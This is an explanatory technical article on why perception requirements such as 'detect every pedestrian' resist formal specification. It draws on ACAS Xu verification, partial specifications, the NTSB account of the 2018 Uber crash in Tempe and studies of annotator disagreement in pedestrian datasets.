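# Why perception requirements resist formal specification

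## What a formal specification needs and why images lack it

A formal specification is a requirement written in mathematical or logical notation, precisely enough that a system either meets it or doesn't. Formal verification means proving that the system meets it for every input the specification covers, whereas testing tries only some of those inputs. Chip designers use formal verification routinely, and software engineers have used it on programs such as device drivers. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the three ingredients of the usual set-up: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to be proved. A verification program takes these and returns yes or no. If the answer is no, it usually also returns a counterexample, which is a concrete run of the system that violates the property.

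The property is hard to supply for cars, drones and robots because their software contains perception components, which turn sensor readings into statements about the world such as "pedestrian, 30 metres ahead". An obvious safety requirement is that the component detects every pedestrian. Any driver understands that requirement, but the component receives a grid of brightness values, and nobody has a formal definition of "pedestrian" over brightness values, so a verifier has nothing exact to check. This distance between raw sensor values and the concepts people use to state requirements is called the semantic gap. A hand-written detector would have the same problem as a neural network, because its requirement would rely on the same missing definition.

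Engineers who still need assurance replace the missing definition with human labels, an error rate, a legal test procedure or a simulator. Each substitute makes some proof or measurement possible but relies on some assumption, and it may close the gap, narrow it or only move it elsewhere. It is easiest to see what these substitutes replace by looking at a neural network whose specification is complete.

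### ACAS Xu, where the inputs have meanings

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises turns when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its developers first built it as a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware. They then explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used an early prototype of these networks as the test case for a new verification method.

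Seven quantities describe the situation: the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its heading angle, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Sheikhi and Bak, in a benchmark built on the same system, list the units as feet, radians, feet per second and seconds. The time and the previous advisory determine which of the 45 networks runs, and the other five quantities are its inputs. The network scores five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

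Because every input has a stated meaning, an English requirement goes over into inequalities almost word for word. One of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked is that if the intruder is far away and much slower than one's own aircraft, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold. Write $\rho$ for the distance, $v_{own}$ and $v_{int}$ for the speeds, and let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ stand for fixed numbers. The property then has the form

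$$\rho \ge a,\quad v_{own} \ge b,\quad v_{int} \le c \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{score}(\text{clear of conflict}) \le d.$$

To prove the property, the method looks for a violation. Each node in the network computes a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with zero, so the network amounts to a list of linear equations plus one "replace with zero" rule per node. The solver adds the inequalities on the left of the arrow and the opposite of the one on the right, then searches for numbers that satisfy everything at once. If none exist, the property holds for all of the infinitely many situations it covers. The zero rules make the problem hard to solve because each of the 300 nodes can either pass its value on or cut it to zero, so a naive search could face $2^{300}$ cases. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, the standard method for systems of linear inequalities. It can break a zero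 rule temporarily and repair it later, and it divides the problem into cases only where repairs keep failing.

The property held on 41 of the 45 networks, and the search ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs took about 110 hours of computing. They are much stronger evidence than the 1.5 million simulated encounters on which earlier certification work had relied. However, Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their program used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and that their safeguards against rounding error do not strictly guarantee a sound proof.

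Another property required that, under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory. The solver found violations on 35 networks, but the behaviour was acceptable because the networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. Finding the right property therefore takes some trial and error even here. But there was no dispute that the intruder in the counterexample was far away; the difficulty was deciding what the aircraft should do.

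The theorem covers only single advisories, and whether two aircraft stay apart over a whole encounter also depends on how they move. More importantly, the distance $\rho$ comes from sensors upstream of the network. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) observe in *CAMUS*, a paper about specifications for perception, that such inputs bypass the problem of perception completely. If the sensors place an intruder 60,000 feet away when it is 6,000 feet away, the theorem is still true but does not help. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, make the point more generally with the rule that a vehicle that sees a pedestrian must stop at least ten feet away. The rule involves a sensor signal, a decision and a physical action, each with its own vocabulary. Verification may be feasible within any one of these levels, and Katz and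 colleagues worked entirely within the decision level, but it is harder between levels.

### The same exercise with a camera

Girard-Satabin and colleagues tried to write the corresponding property for a car's camera. They split "do not run over pedestrians" into two requirements, that the car detects all pedestrians and that it avoids all the pedestrians it has detected. The second resembles ACAS Xu, since its inputs are already positions and speeds. For the first, with $x$ for an image and $f(x)$ for the output of the software, all they could write down was

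$$\forall x \in\ ?,\quad \Phi_?\,(f(x)).$$

In words: for all images in some set, some property holds of the output. Neither the set nor the property is available.

For images, the set of relevant inputs is hard to define. Any grid of pixel values is technically an image, but almost all such grids are noise, and there are too many to check one by one. A black-and-white picture of 9 by 9 pixels has $2^{81}$ possible versions, about $2.4 \times 10^{24}$, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need some 77 million years. A colour thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 levels for each of red, green and blue, has about $10^{7398}$. Even an infinite set can be specified if it has a short description, as in ACAS Xu, where three inequalities pick out the relevant inputs. Street scenes have no such description to separate them from noise. If $x$ ranged over every possible grid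 instead, a solver could return counterexamples that no lens would ever produce, and the property would have to be meaningful for all of them.

The property is the harder part to specify. Stating that the software found all the pedestrians in $x$ requires defining, from the pixel values alone, whether $x$ contains any and where. An exact test for this, run as a program, would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, and there would be no reason to verify the other one. Girard-Satabin and colleagues conclude that anyone who could state this property would already have solved the original problem. Most work on specifying perception tries in some way to get around this circularity argument.

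Even if both blanks were filled, "every pedestrian" would be too strict. In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixel widths, a person 1.7 metres tall covers about 57 rows of pixels at 30 metres, 6 rows at 300 metres and fewer than 2 at a kilometre. The person is a pedestrian at every distance, so the meaning of the word does not help somebody choose the distance beyond which a miss does not count.

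Hidden people are a worse problem, because they make the requirement contradictory. Two scenes that differ only in whether a person is standing wholly behind a parked van produce the same camera image. A detector gives one answer per image, so it must be wrong about at least one of the scenes. Girard-Satabin and colleagues allow for imprecision by requiring only that the detector's description of the scene lie within some tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the truth. This works for a position that is off by half a metre, but not for the hidden person. If two scenes $s_1$ and $s_2$ give the same image, a single answer can be within $\varepsilon$ of both only if the scenes are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. Here the number of people differs by one, so a tolerance on that number would have to be at least 0.5. The requirement therefore needs an explicit exception for people who aren't visible in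 the image, and a rule for those who are only partly visible, such as someone with just an elbow showing.

Three things are therefore missing: the set of inputs, the predicate "contains a pedestrian", and the degree of strictness. The toy problem that Girard-Satabin and colleagues use to illustrate their method shows that images as such are not the cause. Its inputs are small black-and-white grids such as the 9 by 9 one above. An obstacle is a white pixel, and the software must answer "change direction" if and only if at least one white pixel lies in the bottom half of the grid. They remark that an obstacle can be formally characterized in this world.

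| | ACAS Xu, distant slow intruder | 9 by 9 toy grid | Street camera, every pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of inputs | Ranges of distance, angle and speed | All grids of zeros and ones | No description separates street images from other arrays |
| Predicate | "Distant" means $\rho \ge a$ | "Obstacle" means a white pixel in the bottom half | No definition over pixels |
| Strictness | Score at most $d$, without exception | Right answer every time | "Every" is unattainable for distant or hidden people |

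### How far the circularity argument reaches

The argument has real force, but it proves somewhat less than it seems to.

For many programs, a specification is much simpler than the program. "The output contains the same items as the input, in ascending order" specifies a sorting routine without describing how to sort. So being able to state a requirement does not generally mean having already done the job. Detection is different because its output is just the answer to a question, and checking whether "yes, there is a pedestrian" is correct means answering that question again. The argument seems right on this point, since checking the result is the same task as producing it.

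The argument has two gaps. First, a definition could be exact but too slow to use in a car. A test that took a year per image could still serve as a specification. Nobody has a slow definition either, so this gap is theoretical for now, but it means the argument shows only that the definition is as hard as perfect detection with unlimited time, not that it is impossible. Second, the argument assumes that the definition has to work from the image alone. Someone who knows what was in front of the camera when it took the picture can say whether the detector was right without defining anything over pixels. Girard-Satabin and colleagues do this with a simulator whose settings record where it has placed the pedestrians.

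Seshia and colleagues had raised the problem earlier, in a paper whose first version dates from July 2016. They ask what the specification would be for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects, but give no answer. In their view, writing one is hard and "perhaps even impossible if the task involves a version of the Turing test", that is, if the standard of correctness is what a human judge would say. This differs slightly from the circularity argument, in which the definition is out of reach because it would be too powerful. Here, there may be no definition to find beyond people's verdicts. Seshia and colleagues instead specify the behaviour of the whole vehicle, such as the distance it keeps from any object. *VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit that also works from system-level specifications, still describes a formal specification for perception as "extremely difficult, if not impossible".

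### Partial specifications and the grounding problem

The circularity argument rules out a complete definition, one that settles the right answer for every image, but a requirement can settle much less and still be useful. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) work out what such a partial requirement could look like. They were adapting ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, to components that learn from examples. The standard assumes that the safety requirements of each component are completely specified. Weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it, they calculate that only about half of the verification and testing methods remain usable without a specification, even if engineers can read and understand the implementation.

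They argue that a training set cannot replace the missing specification. A specification may cover infinitely many cases, while a training set is finite, may not be representative, and underrepresents dangerous situations because these are rare. They also point out that engineers turned to machine learning because perception is hard to specify. Their proposed rule would allow machine learning for a safety requirement only if the requirement cannot be specified completely or a conventional program cannot acceptably implement it.

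Sometimes a stronger requirement is easier to specify. Salay and Czarnecki hold that "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" is not completely specifiable but "detect obstacles within 10 meters" could be, using radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and conventional signal processing. A system that detects all obstacles also detects all pedestrians, which is enough if the goal is to avoid hitting anyone. It is not enough if the vehicle must hit one of two obstacles and has to know which is the person. "Obstacle" may also be less well defined than they suggest, since a drifting plastic bag reflects laser light too, but this vagueness is much easier to manage.

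Where the concept of a pedestrian is unavoidable, Salay and Czarnecki use conditions that only partly define it. A sufficient condition identifies some pedestrians, such as any object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected, in a standing posture. It misses a person in a wheelchair, a person with one arm and a person whose head is out of sight. A necessary condition rules out things that are not pedestrians, such as anything 8 feet tall or more. Salay and Czarnecki sensibly say that both conditions hold only "with high likelihood", since a street performer on stilts would break the height rule. Developers can still use such conditions to check training data, to steer training, or to raise an alarm on the road when the detector's output violates one.

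These conditions run into what Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. The sufficient condition is easy to write in formal logic as a statement that there exist two legs, a torso, a head and so on, suitably connected. But checking it against an array of pixels requires definitions of "leg", "torso" and "head", and these terms are no more definable over pixels than "pedestrian" was. The height rule has a milder version of the same problem. The pixel array doesn't contain height in feet, so something must first decide which pixels belong to one object and how far away that object is. Salay and Czarnecki suggest specification languages closer to the image, such as models of the body as an arrangement of parts, though they concede that such a model is itself partly trained from examples.

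An invariant is a kind of partial specification that seems to avoid the problem. It specifies a change to the input that must not change the output. For example, shifting the content of an image one pixel to the right must not change the detector's answer. In symbols, $F(g(I)) = F(I)$ for every image $I$, where $F$ is the detector and $g$ is the shift. This requirement is stated entirely in terms of pixels, so nobody needs to know whether the image contains a pedestrian.

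Taken literally, the condition that a shift must not change the detector's answer is too strong. If each shift fills the empty column on the left with black, repeating it as many times as the image is wide turns any image entirely black. The detector must therefore give every image the answer it gives to a black rectangle, so the only detectors that satisfy the invariant for all images are those that always answer yes and those that always answer no. A sensible version has to exempt shifts that push the pedestrian out of the frame, but writing that exemption requires knowing where the pedestrian is, which brings back the need for the missing predicate. The rule becomes reasonable to verify if it is restricted to small shifts of particular photographs that somebody has already labelled, but it then relies on the labels to identify pedestrians. Even a well-restricted invariant enforces only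 consistency, so a detector that never reports anyone satisfies it.

Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, call writing formal specifications for such systems "an open challenge" and describe the grounding problem in robots. To monitor a property like "the robot is near the obstacle", an engineer needs another classifier or detector to determine when the robot is near, and that module introduces its own errors.

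They propose defining the predicate by example. A pretrained network turns each camera image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar scenes tend to get similar embeddings. "Near the obstacle" then means that the current image's embedding lies within a set distance of a reference photograph's embedding. In one of their illustrations, the condition is that a robot's gripper has not grasped an object, and the threshold is 0.409. Over four time steps, the distance to the nearest reference image rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The last distance exceeds the threshold, so the monitor reports a violation in that frame, where the gripper holds the object.

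This gives a formal predicate over images that always has an exact answer. The circularity argument does not apply, because the predicate is not claimed to be the true definition of grasping. A proof that some system satisfies it would be a proof about distances from a handful of reference photographs, so its agreement with the ordinary concept has to be tested by experiment. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that closeness between embeddings is not guaranteed to match the distinctions a monitor needs. They set the thresholds from sample data, with a statistical guarantee that holds if the images the robot later encounters come from the same distribution as the samples, and they test the monitors against the robot's true state.

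## The 2018 Tempe collision and the definition of a pedestrian

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was walking a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 45 mph, with one operator in the driver's seat who was supposed to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the vehicle's data, and its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the software classified Herzberg at each moment and where it expected her to go.

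The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. The software's errors are therefore only part of the explanation, but they would have remained even if an attentive operator had compensated for them.

### What the software recorded

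The software combined data from lidar, radar and cameras to track each object near the vehicle. It classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It predicted the object's path from its tracking history, meaning its previously detected locations, and from a goal associated with its class. For example, the goal of a vehicle in a travel lane was generally to follow that lane.

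| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Static | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane | None |
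| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path | Plan to steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Emergency recognized; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Suppression ends; alert sounds; plan to slow gradually |

The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact. The car had already slowed by a few miles per hour, but only because its route included a right turn just ahead.

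The one-second delay in braking was deliberate. The software declared an emergency if avoiding a collision required decelerating at more than 7 m/s², or increasing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. It held back the brakes for a second while it checked that the hazard was real and gave the operator a chance to act. If the car could still avoid the collision within those limits after that second, it braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

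### Crosswalks and lost history

Two design decisions account for most of the wrong predictions. The simpler one was to discard an object's tracking history whenever its class changed. After each change, the software had only one position for Herzberg, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When her class stayed the same long enough to build a new history, the software combined that history with the goal for the class and predicted that she would travel along the left lane. It switched between these two predictions for almost three seconds while she walked steadily across the road.

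The other decision was to let the software assign the goal of crossing only to pedestrians near a crosswalk, and no goal to pedestrians elsewhere. The software might still predict from a pedestrian's observed velocity that they would cross, but only if it classified them as a pedestrian continuously. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the software could not classify anything as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk. One sentence by the NTSB can be read that way, because it attributes the missing pedestrian classification to the lack of a crosswalk. However, the NTSB's analysis states that the software could identify pedestrians and only failed to give them a goal of jaywalking. This is more plausible, because otherwise the rule about continuously classified pedestrians would never have applied to anyone.

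Jaywalking was foreseeable, since people do not cross only where the law allows. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators told the NTSB that they encountered jaywalkers, and their training covered the situation. Arizona law forbids crossing outside a marked crosswalk between adjacent intersections with traffic signals, but it also requires drivers to take due care to avoid any pedestrian on any roadway.

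### Written definitions and their borderline cases

None of this came from doubt about what a pedestrian is. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) defines a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider, and Herzberg fits every part of it. The definition describes the world rather than the image, so an investigator can apply it, but it gives a verifier no criterion to check against the pixels.

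In Crank v Brooks (1980), an English court reached the same answer about a woman who walked over a pedestrian crossing pushing a bicycle. According to the judgment, as quoted by London Cyclist, she was a "foot passenger", but would not have been if she had put one foot on the pedal and pushed herself along as if on a scooter. Another question is whether the bicycle counts as part of the pedestrian, since its front wheel may enter a lane before she does. A Scottish court treated a woman and her pram as one person in a 1956 case, according to Commercial Motor's *Pedestrian crossings (2)* (1968).

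Whether a person on a scooter is a pedestrian depends on the word "rider", which Czarnecki and Salay leave undefined. In *Selby (Justin) v Director of Public Prosecutions* (1994), the judges defined riding a motorcycle as being carried by it as it moves on its wheels, whether by engine, feet or gravity. If the same test applies to scooters, anyone on one is a rider and so not a pedestrian. But in Vancouver, Washington, people using any human-powered conveyance other than a bicycle are pedestrians under the Vancouver Municipal Code's *7.16.020 Definitions* (2015). That includes people on kick scooters but not those on electric ones.

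The riding test would exclude wheelchair users, because wheelchairs also carry people on wheels. Lawmakers avoid this by listing wheelchair users as pedestrians, as the Kansas Legislature (2017) did. The Arizona Legislature's current *28-101. Definitions* does so too, except where a manual wheelchair qualifies as a bicycle. Combining definitions from different sources can undo this. The Arizona statute defines a vehicle as a device that can transport a person or property on a public highway. Its exceptions include devices moved by human power but do not mention motorized wheelchairs. Read literally, this means someone in a motorized wheelchair is in a vehicle, so they would fail Czarnecki and Salay's definition of a pedestrian, even though the same statute counts them as one.

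Somebody lying in the road is a pedestrian by Czarnecki and Salay's definition, which does not mention posture, but it is doubtful whether they are "afoot", as the Arizona wording requires. Czarnecki and Salay's definition does not specify when somebody climbing out of a car becomes a pedestrian. It also leaves out a person on the kerb who is about to step into the road, even though a car needs to detect that person early.

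The definition of a pedestrian excludes a reflection in a shop window, because a reflection is not a person, but it is harder for a detector to exclude one, because the pixels may look just like those of somebody standing behind the glass. The person reflected may also be in the road, in which case a detector that reports a pedestrian behind the window is right that a pedestrian is present but has the location wrong.

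Czarnecki and Salay use the term "conceptual uncertainty" for a concept that different people can interpret differently. They expect it to affect which scenes developers collect for training and testing, and to increase disagreement between the people who label the images. Traffic laws define pedestrians mainly to settle who must give way, but a car must avoid hitting people whether or not the law counts them as pedestrians. A developer could therefore avoid some of this uncertainty by putting everyone who is on the road and outside a car into one class. Labelers would no longer have to decide whether someone on a scooter or in a wheelchair is a pedestrian, but the class would be less useful for predicting movement, since an electric scooter can go much faster than a person on foot.

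### What a better classifier would have changed

Herzberg's case was not borderline, but the label "bicycle" was not simply a perceptual mistake, because she was pushing one. None of the four classes fit a person pushing a bicycle, and the software's predictions about movement depended on the class. The damaging step was the inference that the bicycle would travel along the lane, as it would have with a rider.

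A classifier that labelled Herzberg a pedestrian from the beginning and kept that label might have prevented the collision, since the software would have kept her history and could have predicted a crossing from her velocity. A more accurate classifier that still made occasional errors might not have prevented it, because each error would have erased the history, and the correct label would still have come without a goal. Better image recognition in particular had little time to help. All the recorded classes came from radar and lidar, and Herzberg becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before the impact.

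Keeping the history, however, could have helped even if every label had stayed wrong. The NTSB placed Herzberg about 10 feet from the median 5.6 seconds before the impact. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left through lane, about 20 feet from the median by the NTSB's road widths, so she was walking at nearly 6 feet per second. The car's lane began 13.6 feet further on. A straight-line prediction has her entering it about 1.5 seconds before the impact, which is when the software first registered her as partly in the car's path. The car was 243 feet away when that prediction became possible, and it needed about 140 feet to stop within the software's own braking limits. This calculation relies on positions that investigators worked out afterwards, and live measurements would have been noisier, but the margin of about 100 feet leaves a lot of room for error.

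Uber later ran the crash data through a version of its software from September 2018, and the NTSB published the result. The new version classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before that time. It also retained tracking history, allowed for jaywalking and contained other changes, so the simulation cannot show how much the better classification contributed.

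The record also shows that the requirement to detect every pedestrian is ambiguous. The software met it from 5.6 seconds before impact if "detect" means reporting an object where the pedestrian was, but never met it if "detect" means assigning her the right class. Neither reading covers her movement, which the decision to brake depended on. Czarnecki and Salay recommend that a specification for pedestrian perception list pose, extent, dynamic state and activity, as well as detection ranges and limits on uncertainty and timing for different scenarios. This would be a far better requirement, but an activity such as "about to cross" is at least as hard to define over pixels as "pedestrian".

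### Avoiding obstacles without classifying them

Perhaps the software should have been able to predict the collision without classifying Herzberg. Raj Rajkumar, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies autonomous vehicles, told KJZZ (2018) that the software should have predicted a collision course with this "obstacle" and did not do so early enough. Salay and Czarnecki similarly suggest specifying obstacles instead of pedestrians. The straight-line prediction above supports this approach because it uses only positions and times. An object at distance $y$ from the car's lane that approaches the lane at speed $v$ enters it after $y/v$ seconds. Distance and speed have exact meanings, like the inputs of ACAS Xu, although the perception system must still measure them and determine which sensor readings belong to the same object.

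The software's "other" label was already close to an obstacle without a class, and the software handled Herzberg badly under that label. It assumed that unknown objects stand still and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. At 1.5 seconds, this led it to plan a manoeuvre to her right, the direction she was walking. A class-free requirement must therefore include an assumption about how unknown objects move.

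At 45 mph and within Uber's braking limits, the car needed about 3.6 seconds to stop, and in that time a person walking at Herzberg's pace covers about 20 feet. If the car cautiously assumed that any object might start moving at that pace, it would have to slow down for every parked car and signpost within about 20 feet of its lane. A detailed map, which Uber's vehicles had, can let the car ignore the signposts but not a bin that somebody put out that morning. Classifying objects lets the car ignore the bin and still be careful about a person standing next to it, who has no velocity yet to extrapolate from.

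The other drawback is false braking. A parked car never hits anything, so a requirement to avoid every obstacle needs a second requirement that limits unnecessary stops. Uber suppressed braking for one second because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. It had also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with that system turned on. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact and prevented the collision in 17 variations; in the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo's system does recognize pedestrians and cyclists, so the results support braking promptly but not doing without object classes.

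After the crash, Uber removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so at 45 mph a car needs about three times as much room to brake and must judge objects from much further away. Needless braking can also cause rear-end collisions. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's vehicles in autonomous mode, 25 were rear-end crashes in which another vehicle hit the test vehicle, although the NTSB does not state how many followed unnecessary braking.

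Uber's revised software predicts an object's movement from both the goals that fit its class and all its previous positions. A wrong class can still distort the prediction, but the software no longer discards the previous positions when the class changes.

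## Disagreement between annotators about what an image shows

The NTSB knew from evidence outside the sensor data that Herzberg was a pedestrian. Developers who test a detector on thousands of street images have no such evidence for each image, so they pay annotators to mark the pedestrians. These labels serve as the ground truth, the answers that count as correct when the developers score the detector. For safety, the most important score is the miss rate, the share of pedestrians actually present that the detector fails to report.

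If annotators can recognize a pedestrian, nobody has to define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, so labels avoid the circularity argument. But labels give a requirement an exact meaning only where annotators agree, and a strict requirement needs them to agree almost always.

### How annotators make labels

Annotators work from written instructions, and different datasets' instructions settle the borderline cases of "pedestrian" differently. *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (2025) reproduces the instructions of Waymo, a driverless taxi company. These instructions count people on kick scooters, even electric ones, as pedestrians, but exclude cyclists, mannequins, posters and reflections. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) classes wheelchair users as riders. *MOTChallenge* (2020), a benchmark for tracking people in video, includes cyclists as targets along with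 walkers. According to the survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), the night-time dataset LLVIP puts everyone in one class, including passengers. A detector that finds every pedestrian under one set of instructions can therefore miss many under another.

The annotator then draws a box around each pedestrian, which is harder when part of the body is hidden. *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (2022) describes how annotators of the Caltech benchmark, a widely used set of street video, drew one box around the visible part and another around their estimate of the whole body. The usual test on this benchmark counts only people who are at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65 per cent visible, according to *Is Faster R-CNN Doing Well for Pedestrian Detection?* (2016). If a parked car hides someone's legs and leaves 66 rows of pixels visible, an annotator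 who estimates the whole body at 100 rows includes this person in the test, at 66 per cent visible, while an annotator who estimates 104 rows excludes them, at 63 per cent.

With the camera from the earlier example, a person 1.7 metres tall who is more than 34 metres away covers fewer than 50 rows of the image and falls below the height limit. Uber's car needed about 43 metres to stop, so the test would leave out people at the distance where braking has to begin.

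Datasets also differ in how they treat figures that nobody can identify. Waymo's annotators leave an object unlabelled if the camera image doesn't show whether it is a pedestrian, so a detector that reports a person there is charged with a false alarm in ordinary scoring. Other datasets mark an "ignore" region, where reporting a person doesn't affect the score. Under either rule, overlooking the figure doesn't raise the detector's miss rate.

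Developers need a rule for when a detection matches a label. The usual rule requires an intersection over union of at least 0.5, meaning that the area shared by the detected and labeled boxes is at least half the total area they cover together. A detected box of the right size can be off sideways by a third of its width and still match.

### New labels for old images

Zhang, Benenson and colleagues (2016), in *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*, compared the Caltech labels and the best detectors of the time with human experts. The experts marked pedestrians in the 4,024 test images, one at a time and in random order, so they had no more information than a detector. When set to find about 95 per cent of the pedestrians, the detectors made ten times as many errors as the experts. Two annotators labelled the same tenth of the images, and their results differed by one box.

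This is close agreement, but it can't support a very strict requirement. The benchmark's standard training images contain about 1,600 pedestrians in 4,250 frames. If the test images are similarly crowded, the two annotators compared their labels on roughly 150 people, so a single difference would be about 0.7 per cent. They also followed the same protocol, so the check could not reveal disagreements about the protocol.

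The original labels were worse, mostly for reasons unrelated to ambiguity. Caltech's annotators labelled only some frames, and software filled in the rest by assuming steady movement between them. People bob up and down as they walk, so most of the boxes were slightly off. Some boxes contained no person, and some people had no box. Zhang and colleagues produced new labels, letting annotators watch the whole video before deciding whether someone was there. *Pedestrian Detection with Autoregressive Network Phases* (2018) describes a later detector whose average miss rate is 6.45 per cent on the original labels and 4.36 per cent, about a third lower, on the new ones.

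More recent work on KITTI, a set of German street images, shows how much depends on legitimate choices. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) had several people search each image and draw boxes around everyone they found. For each box, 11 people then answered whether it showed a real human, and 11 answered what the person was doing. Where opinions on a question were divided, 11 more people answered it. Multiplying the share who saw a human by the share who saw someone standing, walking or running gives a probability that the box contains a pedestrian. For example, if 10 of 11 see a human and 8 of 11 see someone on foot, the probability is 0.66.

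The original labels include 896 pedestrians in the 1,497 images that Penquitt and colleagues used for evaluation. The number of pedestrians the labels missed depends on the probability and minimum height required to count one, and on whether the count includes people in KITTI's "don't care" regions, its version of ignore regions.

| Pedestrians overlooked by the original labels | Any height | At least 25 pixels | At least 40 pixels |
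|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, probability at least 0.5 | 683 | 454 | 157 |
| Whole image, probability at least 0.8 | 272 | 218 | 83 |
| Outside "don't care" regions, probability at least 0.5 | 341 | 228 | 91 |
| Outside "don't care" regions, probability at least 0.8 | 121 | 97 | 42 |

The number of objects that count as pedestrians ranges from 42 to 683, depending on the criteria. Among objects of 25 pixels or more outside the "don't care" regions, raising the required probability from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces the count from 228 to 97. Annotators leaned towards "pedestrian" for the other 131 objects but didn't really agree.

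Asking more people makes the estimated probability more precise, but doesn't move it towards 0 or 1 if the image is unclear. When 11 people answered the single question "Is the object a pedestrian?", the 95 per cent confidence interval was 0.41 wide on average. The full procedure used about 48 answers per object, and the interval was still 0.24 wide. Penquitt and colleagues also found that correcting labels with the cheapest procedures introduced more errors than it removed.

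Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, extended the relabelling to other objects and to three more datasets. Experts who reviewed 600 KITTI images found that the original labels omitted 41.5 per cent of all visible objects, including those in "don't care" regions, and that the new labels still omitted 11.6 per cent. Under the new labels, RT-DETR-L, which was trained on KITTI's own labels, fell from 78.5 to 27.3 in average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects both misses and false alarms. Grounding DINO, a more general detector, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and overtook it. Penquitt and colleagues describe rankings as largely stable across their datasets, but this is a large exception. They attribute it to the detectors trained on KITTI having adapted to its labels, which presumably includes learning what its annotators tend to leave out.

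### Mistakes and ambiguity

A label is a mistake if its annotator would change it after a more careful look. It is ambiguous if careful annotators still disagree because the image or the concept doesn't settle the answer. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) separates these two causes because they need different remedies. Clearer instructions can settle whether a category includes scooter riders, but not what a dark shape 80 metres away is. In practice, the two causes occur together. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) reports that annotators make subjective choices depending on an object's distance or shape.

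Many audits of ImageNet, a collection of photographs long used to compare image classifiers, show the difference between annotators' mistakes and classes that can't be told apart. The original annotators saw a photograph with one proposed class and answered whether that class was present. This led to mistakes, such as accepting "quill" for a feather boa. Other classes, such as "laptop" and "notebook", were impossible to tell apart.

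For *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) had five people reassess 24,889 of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. The researchers kept the original label for the rest because several image classifiers all agreed with it. Each person answered "yes" or "no" only if 95 per cent sure, and otherwise "maybe". The researchers merged the answers with a statistical method that estimates how error-prone each person is. A simple majority vote performed worse, finding only about 72 per cent of the labels that experts had assigned to a sample of images. The researchers discarded the 3,163 images that had no label after merging.

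One study found that classifiers learn the habits of annotators. A photograph of a desktop computer usually shows a monitor and a keyboard too, so a classifier that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the original label about 30 per cent of the time. Two leading classifiers matched it 71 per cent of the time.

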